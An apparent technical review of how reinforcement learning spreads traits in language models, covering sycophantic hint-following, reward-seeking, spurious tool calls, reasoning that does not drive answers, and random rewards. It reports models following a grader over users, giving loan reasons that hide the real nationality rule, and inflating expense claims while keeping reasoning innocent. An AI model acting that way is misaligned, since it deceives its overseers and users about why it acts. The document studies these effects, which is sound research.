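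Long responses are a bigger obstacle, because the log of the ratio is a sum over tokens and its variance grows with length. If the variance is proportional to length and the ratios are roughly log-normal, an effective size of 450 drops to about 140 for responses ten times as long, and to about 11 for responses thirty times as long. The experiments used responses of at most 256 tokens. For reasoning models that write thousands of tokens, fresh samples from checkpoints far apart will often give a better measurement.

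Control traits show how far a trait can move when nothing connects it with success. Five controls are too few, because a trait as neutral as they are still has a one-in-six chance of moving further than all of them. With nineteen controls, that chance falls to 5%. The controls should also be about as common as the trait of interest, since a phrase that the model almost never writes is unlikely to change much in frequency.

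### The table of responses

The previous section described the simplest experiment, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Every response has a hidden quality $q$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and earns a reward with a probability that depends only on $q$. The response has the trait if

$$\mu+\gamma\,q+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\xi>0,$$

where $\xi$ is independent noise, $\mu$ sets how common the trait is, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it goes with quality. All responses start out equally likely, and each GRPO update uses eight samples for each of 64 prompts.

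In this construction, removing the trait from a response would leave the reward unchanged, and responses share no parameters. The trait can therefore rise only because better responses happen to have it more often, which also limits the rise. For example, if a trait started at 50% with $\gamma=0.5$ and training put all the probability on the best response to every prompt, the trait would end at roughly 83%, the share of best responses that have it.

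With at least 64 sampled responses per update, the summed covariances were within 0.0052 of the true change after 2,000 updates. With fewer, the error reached 0.024. Those sample sizes probably don't apply to language models, because an update to the table changes the probabilities for only 64 of the 512 prompts, leaving most ratios at exactly 1, whereas an update to a language model slightly changes the probability of every response.

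The table also understates the role of chance. Each prompt has its own logits, so random changes across the 512 prompts mostly cancel. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a random change in a phrase's probability in one context can spread to others.

### Hints that are right some of the time

Soubki and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. In five versions of the training, each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whatever the hint. Each version had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

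The trait was a form of sycophancy, the tendency to follow a wrong suggestion. Counting agreement with wrong hints would overstate it, because a model that can't do the arithmetic sometimes picks the suggested option anyway. The researchers therefore paired each of 512 test questions with two different wrong hints, shown separately. The score is how often the model chose the first hint's option when it saw that hint, minus how often it chose the same option when it saw the other hint. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses or always answers A, and one that copies every hint scores 1.

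At the end of training, the models from the 50%, 75% and 90% versions followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint versions, the effect of the hint was near zero. Averaged over the three runs, the summed covariances differed from the direct measurement by less than 0.033 in every version.

As Soubki and colleagues stress, the reward function depended only on correctness. But following the hint affected correctness, because it determined which option the model chose. If a model would otherwise guess, following a hint that is right half the time doubles its success rate from 25% to 50%.

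| Hint correct in training | Expected reward for always following it | Expected reward for picking one of the other three at random | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | near zero |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | near zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | almost always followed |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | almost always followed |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | almost always followed |

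Following the hint earned more reward than guessing in exactly the versions where hint-following spread. Responses were limited to 16 tokens, which left the model hardly any room to work out $(36+22)\times6$ before answering, so the hint was probably the best information it had. Like the phrase that comes before the method in the previous section, following the hint has a positive true advantage, and every unbiased estimator reinforces it.

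If this reading is right, a model that already solved 80% of the questions should learn to copy hints in the 90% version and ignore them in the 50% version, because following the hint generally increases reward when the hint is right more often than the model is on its own. The experiment did not test this prediction.

The result for the 10% version is a little puzzling, because a hint that is usually wrong is still informative. A model that avoided the suggested option and guessed among the others would be right 30% of the time and score −1/3 on the sycophancy measure. The trained models stayed near zero, perhaps because a gain of 5 percentage points over plain guessing is too weak a signal for 100 updates.

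Every hint in the test was wrong, so agreeing with the hint never earned a reward on those prompts. Anyone who used the reward there in place of $w$ would have predicted that agreement would fall, but in three versions it rose to nearly 100%. The increase came from the training prompts and carried over to the test prompts through shared weights, even though the test hints were worded differently. A developer can therefore miss a harmful habit by checking only whether it correlates with reward on the prompts where it does harm.

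The paper's opening analogy has a similar flaw. It presents the tail of the male long-tailed widowbird as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment the paper cites, artificially lengthening males' tails increased their mating success, which is the reward in this analogy.

### Features inside a model

Some traits aren't visible in a response's text, so Soubki and colleagues looked for them in the model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of them interpretable. Theirs was for the thirteenth of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B-Base and had 32,768 features, of which at most 100 are active at any token. They scored a response on each feature by taking the feature's highest activation across the response's tokens.

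The researchers chose the features before training. The untrained model wrote eight responses to each of 300 GSM8K problems, and they correlated every feature with correctness on half of the problems and checked the result on the other half. They kept the five features with the highest correlations (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five with the lowest (−0.37 to −0.40), and, as controls, five with correlations close to zero.

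To keep the transmission term at zero, the team trained only the layers above the thirteenth, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. Over three runs of 20 updates, the covariance for each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the freshly measured change, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.02.

Given the identity, those figures mainly show that 512 responses per update were enough. The direction of the changes is more informative because it could have been different. Features that correlated positively with correctness at the start generally became stronger, those that correlated negatively generally became weaker, and the controls ended close to where they began. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, but accuracy on the training batches kept climbing, from an average of 16% in the first three batches to 63% in the last three. The initial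 correlation therefore indicated the direction of a feature's change, but not its size or duration.

Response length might explain part of this early movement. The prompt contained four worked examples, and after such a prompt a base model often answers the question and then invents another. The grader took the last answer in the response, so it would have marked such a response wrong. Learning to stop would therefore raise accuracy quickly. It would also weaken any feature that is active mostly in the extra text, and a shorter response gives every feature fewer chances to reach a high maximum. Plotting response lengths alongside the features would test this explanation.

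Another weakness is that the correlations used to choose features pooled responses to different problems, so a feature could qualify merely because it is active on easy ones. Subtracting each problem's average from both the feature and the reward before correlating them would leave only the differences between responses to the same problem, which are all that an update can act on.

### When an update changes the score itself

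In a further experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers. The same text could then get a different feature score after an update, so the transmission term of the Price equation was no longer zero. The average size of this term was 55% of the average observed change for features with positive initial correlations and 2% for those with negative ones.

Feature 27505 correlated positively with correctness, yet its average level fell over the first three updates in all three runs. In the first run, selection raised the average by about 0.10, because responses that strongly activated the feature in the old model became more common. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same text activated the feature less strongly in the updated model. Someone who tracked only the average would have wrongly concluded that training was weeding out responses with this feature.

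The probability ratios were in poor shape here. Across three updates at once, the effective sample size was between 6 and 12 out of 512, and the average ratio, which should be 1, was as low as 0.26. The team divided both terms by the average ratio, which helps, and then checked the result by a method that needs no ratios at all. Let $A$ be the average score of fresh responses from the old model, as read by the old model. Let $B$ be the average score of fresh responses from the new model, also as read by the old model, and let $C$ be the average for those same new responses as read by the new model. Then

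$$\text{selection}=B-A,\qquad\text{transmission}=C-B.$$

For feature 27505 in the first run, fresh samples gave $+0.097$ and $-0.143$, which confirmed the opposite signs. The two methods agreed less well on other estimates. For one control feature, the selection term was $+0.009$ with the ratios and $-0.042$ with fresh samples. The fresh-sample method works for checkpoints any distance apart, so it is safer when the effective sample size is low.

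The check also showed that selection lowered all five controls over the first three updates of the first run, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. One control fell by 0.14, which was larger than the rise in two of the five positively correlated features, although different features are not on strictly comparable scales. A trait that is initially uncorrelated with reward can still change because it shares weights with other traits or, in this case, perhaps because responses got shorter.

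### From accounting to forecasting

The Price equation accounts only for past changes. A forecast would need an additional rule that predicts future ratios from quantities known beforehand. Unlike the Price equation, which is a mathematical identity, such a rule can make wrong predictions.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives such a rule for one trait, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. The alternative is a model that has learned to take rewarded actions without considering reward.

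The toy model sorts every response into one of these two kinds. For each training environment, it tracks how often the model seeks reward, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs when it doesn't. It assumes the following:

- The more successful kind of response becomes more common.
- Each skill improves faster the more responses use it, and both can eventually reach the same maximum.
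- Habits and skills transfer between environments, and transfer more when the environments are similar.
- Getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the reward-seeking responses, and the reverse is also true. The author considers this assumption unrealistic.
- Training covers all the environments at once.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant in two ways. It may start out more successful and take over before the ordinary skill catches up, or it may start out equally successful and improve faster. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes the feedback by which a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on.

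Variety changes the outcome because every environment can reinforce a general habit. In a simplified model, let $f$ be the share of responses that seek reward and $\Delta$ their lead in success rate. An average gradient step raises the habit's logit by $\eta f(1-f)\Delta$, so while the habit is rare, $1/f$ falls by about $\eta\Delta$ per update. To become common, a habit found in one response in 1,000 therefore needs a total $\eta\Delta$ over all updates ten times as large as one found in one in 100. In a single environment, ordinary skill may improve enough to eliminate $\Delta$ long before then. If the habit transfers fully between environments and ordinary skills do not transfer at all, ten environments supply ten times the total, which can make up for the habit being ten times rarer.

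In the toy model, too, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win forms a nearly straight line against its initial probability on a log-log plot. Further simulations used environments that differed in similarity, starting skills and learning speed. More variety still favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred no worse than ordinary skills.

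The argument depends mostly on those two conditions. One reader of the post objected that the model includes no penalty for acquiring a skill. If reward-seeking adds a layer of reasoning on top of the ordinary skill in each environment, a penalty would favour improving the ordinary skill directly. The reader also noted that arithmetic transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might favour general competence as much as attention to the grader. The author warns against taking the details seriously and proposes testing them on small language models, where researchers could set the initial lead of reward-seeking and measure how well it transfers.

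Trait Selection Decomposition (van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organizations, December 2026) quantifies the training pressures behind a trait, so researchers can compare and test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The team checked the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. If developers can identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait, they can try to change that part of training instead of suppressing the trait afterwards.

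Evidence on whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The toy model could explain both results if o3's training was more varied than Olmo 3's. Testing that explanation would require runs that differ only in the variety of their tasks, whereas each study compared stages of an existing run.

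## Cases from tool use, written reasoning and random rewards

In the divisor example, a phrase that the grader ignored could become more common by chance, or because it led to a better method, came after one, or shared parameters with one. The cause is harder to identify in a real training run. The surest way is to force or block the choice and see whether the reward changes, but few experiments have done that.

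### Tool calls set off by a tag

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 problems from DeepMath, a set of maths problems, and rewarded only the final answer. In each run they attached a meaningless cue to every question of one kind. The cues for factual questions were a source tag resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags.

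They define spurious tool use by two conditions. For a question $x$, a cue $c$ and a tool $T$,

$$\pi_\theta(T\mid x,c)\gg\pi_\theta(T\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(R=1\mid x,T)\le P(R=1\mid x,\text{not }T).$$

The cue must make the call much more likely, and the call must not make a correct answer more likely. To test the first condition, the researchers wrote each mathematics test problem with and without the cue and compared how often the agent searched the web.

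| Cue on factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath, with and without cue | Searches on GSM8K, with and without cue | Accuracy on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |

In agents trained without any cue, the same cues raised searching by at most 1.8 percentage points.

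The agent isn't penalized for an unneeded search if it ignores the results and still answers correctly. With the web-index tag, searches on GSM8K rose by 39 points while accuracy fell by only 1.4, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the extra searches. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points. Extra searches would explain only 9.5 points of that drop even if every one had spoiled a correct answer, so the instruction must also have lowered accuracy in some other way.

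A forgiving reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because in these runs the cue appeared only on factual questions during training. Searching helps on those questions, so it had a positive true advantage and training would reinforce it. The habit must have spread to mathematics problems through shared parameters, much as hint-following carried over to test prompts whose hints were all wrong.

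The forgiving reward matters more when some of the cued training examples are mathematics problems. With the answer-tag instruction, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by about 12 points when 80% or 90% of the cued examples were factual, and by 2.1 points or less when 70% or fewer were. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, but its position is uncertain because they trained each setting only once.

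The starting model also mattered. Cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, raised searching by at most 3.5 points when attached to factual questions. The agent can tell from a factual question alone that a search would help, so it doesn't need a cue. It seems to have relied on one only if the starting model already associated that cue with looking something up.

Programming cues on the mathematics problems caused no comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. The researchers conclude that shortcuts form only for tools the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. A simpler explanation is that Python added little reward on the mathematics problems, so training hardly reinforced calling it and there was little of this behavior to carry over to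 factual questions.

The researchers measured the first condition of their definition and inferred the second from the type of problem. They never forced or blocked a search on the same mathematics problem.

### Reasoning that does not carry the answer

A model may also write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before an answer that doesn't depend on them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, presented at the ICML conference, measure this by cutting the reasoning short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

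$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\operatorname{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. The score is zero if the model is equally sure of its answer wherever the reasoning stops.

Suppose the answer has probability 0.25 for the first half of the reasoning and 1 for the second half. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.19. If the probability instead rose to 1 after a tenth of the reasoning, the score would be 0.04. A low score can therefore mean that the model ignored its reasoning, or that the useful part came early and the rest was padding.

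The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, assesses what an outside reader could work out from the text. The researchers removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures generally rose on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning was clear at the start, it tended to stay clear, and the rank correlation between initial and final sufficiency was 0.62.

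The researchers also trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was on average about five percentage points more accurate than the one that reasoned first. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. This kind of intervention, which the tool-use experiment lacked, shows that the model could learn to answer the first group of tasks just as well without writing any reasoning.

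Causal importance can fall in two ways, and the before-and-after scores combine them. The model may write text with less content, which is selection in the Price equation. Or the same text may matter less because the model has learned to answer without it, which is transmission. Scoring the same texts with both versions of the model would separate the two effects.

In the second case, once the model can answer directly, the reasoning loses its advantage, like the phrase before the method. The reward then does nothing to remove the text, so it can stay the same or drift. Drift would also fit the near-even split between tasks that rose and tasks that fell.

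Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks with scores near zero and trained the model to imitate a few reasoning texts before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these texts as if teaching a student, and the researchers left the final answers out of the training.

| Texts imitated | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
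| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off near 0.3 without the texts and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of them. So useful reasoning was possible on these tasks, but without the texts the model probably wrote it too rarely for an outcome reward to reinforce it.

Adding either measure to the reward also generally raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same, although it didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the measurement with paraphrases of the question removed, and most of the improvement seems to have been real. A model could also raise its causal importance score by delaying its conclusion, because the score is higher when the answer becomes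 likely only near the end of the reasoning.

### Loan decisions with unrelated reasons

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge invented loan applications. They prompted it to reason step by step and then give a recommendation. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, with smaller rewards for a valid format. After training with GRPO, the model followed this rule on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, mostly while repeating the applicant's details, compared with 42.8% before training.

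The model's stated reasons changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the applicant spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model called the deficit a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian but found a high risk of default when he was American.

To see whether the recommendation depended on the reasoning, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning, and had the model write the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So nationality mainly influenced the recommendation through the tone of the reasoning.

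Under this policy, writing favourably about a Canadian raises the expected reward, so the tone has a positive true advantage and is not incidental. A reader who took the stated reasons at face value would still be misled. The particular reasons may be incidental, since praise for steady employment might work no better than any other favourable sentence. The experiment can't settle this because it kept each text whole. Swapping one favourable reason for another would test this directly.

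The researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model tended to cite the relevant attribute more often after training if citing it had correlated with correct answers beforehand, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and a language model judged what counted as citing. When the rule approved only applicants with a negative net income, the trained model often discussed income but treated small surpluses as worrying and small deficits as negligible.

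### The vestigial-reasoning hypothesis

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, used the loan experiment to argue that much written reasoning is a leftover from earlier training, like a vestigial organ. At first, training reinforces whatever reasoning accompanies a rewarded answer. Meanwhile, the model may learn to find the answer in a single pass through the network, without written reasoning. Written reasoning then earns no more reward than answering directly, so training neither makes it more common nor removes it.

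Arditi tested this by making the trained loan model give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt, which asked for reasoning, and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give 50%. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. But the drop could equally mean that the model still relied partly on the reasoning.

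Reasoning can persist after it stops affecting the answer. But if a piece of text only accompanies success, as with the phrase that follows the method, the gradient terms from its own tokens average to zero. Reasoning that once helped and later became unnecessary is therefore the clearest candidate for the label "vestigial".

Readers raised several objections:

- One reader argued that the model decides from the prompt and then uses its own reasoning as a convenient record of the decision. Training had never given it a reason to distrust that record, so the 85% figure might not survive longer or more varied training. In reply, Arditi let the model continue reasoning after the swap, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. With the second half of the reasoning deleted and rewritten, it fell to 37%. The model could therefore often recover the rule from the prompt.
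- Another reader expected 85% to be low, because the reasoning often ends by saying whether the applicant is likely to repay. In that case the text already contains the recommendation.
- A third reader doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive a strong length penalty, familiar inputs and a reward based purely on outcomes. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but warned that it could also encourage the model to hide information in fewer words.
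- Someone else pointed out that many problems are too hard to solve in a single pass. Biddulph replied that the model might then do several steps at once but still write out each one.

One commenter described a similar result with a model that filed expense claims. The model earned more reward for larger claims but lost reward if it openly planned to lie. It learned to inflate the numbers while its reasoning looked innocent, and it kept inflating them when the commenter deleted the reasoning. This run differs from one where reward depended only on the outcome, because the penalty applied directly to the written reasoning.

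### Rewards from a coin

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math improved at mathematics even when its rewards were random, with less consistent results for other models. They suggested that clipping favours behaviour that is already likely under the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributed the gains to test problems in the model's pretraining data. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave lasting gains, but random and inverted rewards did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejected the clipping explanation and argued that a more accurate model has fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that the effect depends on the training prompts.

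A random reward cannot tell the model which answers are right. If $R$ is independent of the response, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=0,$$

so an unbiased estimator has no average direction. Subtracting the group's mean makes this more robust. For any fixed set of responses, exchanging the zeros and ones of a fair coin reverses every advantage, and both versions are equally likely. The average is therefore zero even if the program divides by response length or the sampler discards unlikely tokens. With raw coin-flip rewards, either of those could leave a systematic push.

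Random updates can still change average behaviour. For a smooth quantity $f$, such as the frequency of a phrase, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give the expected change as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_\theta^2 f\;C\big),$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the gradient estimate. Suppose random updates add noise with variance 1 to the logit of a choice that the model makes 10% of the time. The average frequency rises to about 13%, because an increase in the logit adds more than an equal decrease removes. Above 50% the effect reverses, and noise lowers the average.

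Mao and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on synthetic arithmetic problems. Each run made 500 updates with groups of four, and rewards were given either for correct answers or at random by coin flip. The checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the test problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next checkpoint came from mid-training, a later stage of pretraining with more task-focused data, and started at 13.5%. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%.

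The best runs make random rewards look more effective than they were. Across all twelve mid-training checkpoints, 96 runs used random rewards. Of these, 40 finished above their starting accuracy, 55 finished below it and one finished level with it. The average gain was only about 3.7 points. A model that starts near 20% has much more room to rise than to fall, so a few lucky runs can lift the average.

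Several controls narrow down the cause:

- **Clipping.** In a separate set of 55 runs, no token's probability moved far enough for clipping to take effect. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four still gained more than ten points, so clipping is not necessary for such gains. None of the 15 runs with groups of eight gained that much, which would fit their less noisy updates, but a larger earlier sweep found hardly any difference between the two sizes.
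- **The reference term.** Most of the random-reward runs included a small extra term that was meant to keep the model near its starting point. As written, its gradient pushes down whatever the model sampled, and this push need not average to zero when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. Large gains also occurred without the term, in the experiment with shared responses described below.
- **The prompt.** On a late mid-training checkpoint, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy moved by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs, up in four and down in twelve. When random tokens replaced the whole prompt, it moved that far in none of 32. The two sets of random text differed in other ways too, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

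The most informative experiment gave two checkpoints the same responses and the same coin flips, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
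| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Both learners had the same number of wrong responses rewarded by chance, so that number can't explain the gap between them. Something in the starting weights must matter. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because only one of the six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and that comparison tested the size of the change in either direction rather than improvement.

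Some of the apparent gains also depend on how the model presents its answers. Of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 15 finished at 50% or more under a lenient grader. All 15 scored below 50% when the answer had to appear on the requested line, and 11 scored zero. In the experiment with shared responses, a third grading method ignored anything the model wrote after inventing a new question. The pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% under this method, instead of 2.5%, and fell to between 21% and 29% on average. The mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39%, and none of its 32 runs lost more than ten points.

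Random variation in the direction of each update explains why identical settings can produce such different results, but not why one checkpoint's accuracy mostly rose and the other's mostly fell under the third grader. The second-order effect might explain this, since it tends to make rare behaviour more common and common behaviour rarer, and shared parameters can spread that change from nonsense prompts to real problems. Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open but suggest that the model may simply learn a more reliable way of writing its answers. To test this, one could instruct the untrained checkpoint to write in the style of a successful run. If the style is responsible, accuracy should rise without any training.

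## Separating what helped from what was merely present

A phrase that the grader ignores can become more common by luck, because it follows a good choice, because the model has come to depend on it, or because it shares parameters with something useful. A developer who wants to stop the rise can change how the algorithm assigns credit, the training data, or the reward. Assigning credit more finely keeps the objective the same and mostly removes noise. New data can remove the reason the phrase helps the model earn reward. Changing the reward to penalize the phrase is the most drastic step because it also changes which responses count as good.

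### Resampling from a chosen point

One can estimate the expected reward just after a choice, without a learned critic, by sampling new continuations from that point and averaging their rewards. VinePPO, first released in 2024, does this at every boundary between reasoning steps and credits each step with the change in estimated reward from its start to its end.

When "Let's be careful" comes before the choice of method, continuations succeed 50% of the time from the start and 74% of the time from just after the phrase. The difference equals the phrase's true advantage of +0.24. For the phrase that follows factoring, the success rate does not change.

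Small effects are expensive to measure. Suppose continuations succeed 55% of the time with a phrase and 50% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, each branch needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.4975}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}560$$

continuations, or 3,120 in total. If each one runs to 2,000 tokens, a single decision point costs 6.2 million tokens. A whole update on 64 prompts, with eight responses of 4,000 tokens each, needs only about 2 million. The 48-point gap between having and not having the phrase in the example would take just 13 continuations per branch.

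To find out whether a phrase helps in general, it's better to test it at many points, with one continuation on each branch. On easy prompts both branches then succeed, and on hard ones both fail, which removes some of the noise. With success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting an average gap of five percentage points takes about 1,040 pairs.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the sample size. VinePPO compares a step with what the policy would have written on average. Once the model writes the phrase 90% of the time, the expected reward before it is $0.9\times0.74+0.1\times0.26=0.692$, so the phrase's credit is only 0.048, even though removing it would still lower success by 48 points. Credit values from training therefore hide the model's dependence on a phrase it almost always writes, but preventing the model from writing the phrase reveals it.

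### Resampling during training

Training needs less precision than a diagnosis because errors in the credit average out over many responses. In the earlier example, random updates typically moved the independent phrase's frequency by 2.7 percentage points while the model learned to factor. Estimating each success rate from nine continuations would reduce that drift to about 1.2 points.

That takes 81 extra continuations for a group of eight: nine after each response's opening choice, plus nine shared ones from the prompt. Sampling 89 full responses instead would generate about the same amount of text and reduce the drift to about 0.8 points. A larger group is therefore better than resampling for choices near the start of a response, at least when there is enough compute to train on the extra responses. Resampling makes more sense near the end, where continuations are short.

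*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by resampling at only a few points. It selects step boundaries where the model's prediction for one of the next eight tokens is uncertain. It samples eight continuations at each chosen point, up to 40 per group of eight responses. Because an average of eight 0/1 rewards has a standard error of up to 0.18, the method mixes it with the group's mean reward, giving the average from the continuations two thirds of the weight. Changes in this mixed estimate between points shift credit along the response but leave the average advantage per token as GRPO set it.

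| Training DeepSeekMath-7B for 1,000 updates | Extra continuations per update | GPU-hours | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | not reported | 17.6% |
| VinePPO | 27,265 | 944 | 17.3% |
| ProbePO | at most 2,560 | 231 | 19.3% |

In this comparison, VinePPO did no better than GRPO, although it assigns credit in far more detail. ProbePO also beat GRPO on two other models, by 1.9 and 2.9 points, and on one of them it led by two points when both methods had trained for the same amount of time. Part of the gain came from choosing where to measure, since measuring at random places lowered the average by 1.3 points.

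Credit estimates for individual steps are still imprecise. One correct response to a question about paths along a cube detoured into a graph search before returning to a counting argument. The detour's estimated advantage was −0.41 with eight continuations per point, but −0.10 with 32 pooled continuations.

*ForkGRPO* (2026), which works with diffusion language models, tested how often a small sample of continuations gets the sign of a step's credit right. The sign matched the estimate from 32 continuations 74% of the time with two continuations, 84% with four, 92% with eight and 95% with sixteen. These rates are somewhat inflated because the small samples came from the same 32 continuations.

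Finer credit assignment helps with chance coincidences. In the other three situations it removes noise, but the phrase still spreads because exact credit leaves the average update unchanged.

### Re-feeding the text is not an exact replay

Most programs resample from the middle of a response by feeding the saved text back to the model as a new prompt. This restores the model's original state only approximately, because GPU rounding depends on which requests run together and on whether the program processes tokens in bulk or one at a time. The next-token probabilities therefore shift a little.

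*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) used GSM8K to measure the consequences of re-feeding text instead of resuming from saved state. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, the experiment compared success after the chosen token and after the runner-up, with four continuations for each in the main setup. One pass resumed from the internal state saved during generation, a second repeated the same requests to measure background noise, and a third re-fed the text.

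In the main setup, re-feeding changed the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) at 33.8% of the points where at least one pass gave a nonzero estimate. Repeating the first pass changed it at 15.1%. Across six configurations and three models, the rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-feeding than with repetition. Most changes were to or from zero, and full reversals between positive and negative happened at no more than 6.2% of points. The average shift was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

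These figures matter less for training than they seem to. All three passes used the same random seeds, so a tiny numerical difference could change a continuation much as a new seed would. An estimate from four continuations would often change with a new seed anyway. Averages over many tokens should therefore be reliable.

Picking out individual "critical" tokens is less safe. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in absolute value. Of the tokens selected under either re-feeding or resuming, 34% to 90% were selected under both, compared with 63% to 96% for a plain repeat. In a test at 395 points, using software whose rounding does not depend on batching removed every disagreement. The study cost less than $10 in computing, so anyone who publishes token-level credits can afford to repeat the measurement and report the background noise.

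### Cheaper estimates of credit

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed many substitutes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) covers 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 for assigning credit in language-model training. Of these, 31 are for agents or a mix of agents and reasoning, 21 are for reasoning alone, and four are for multi-agent systems.

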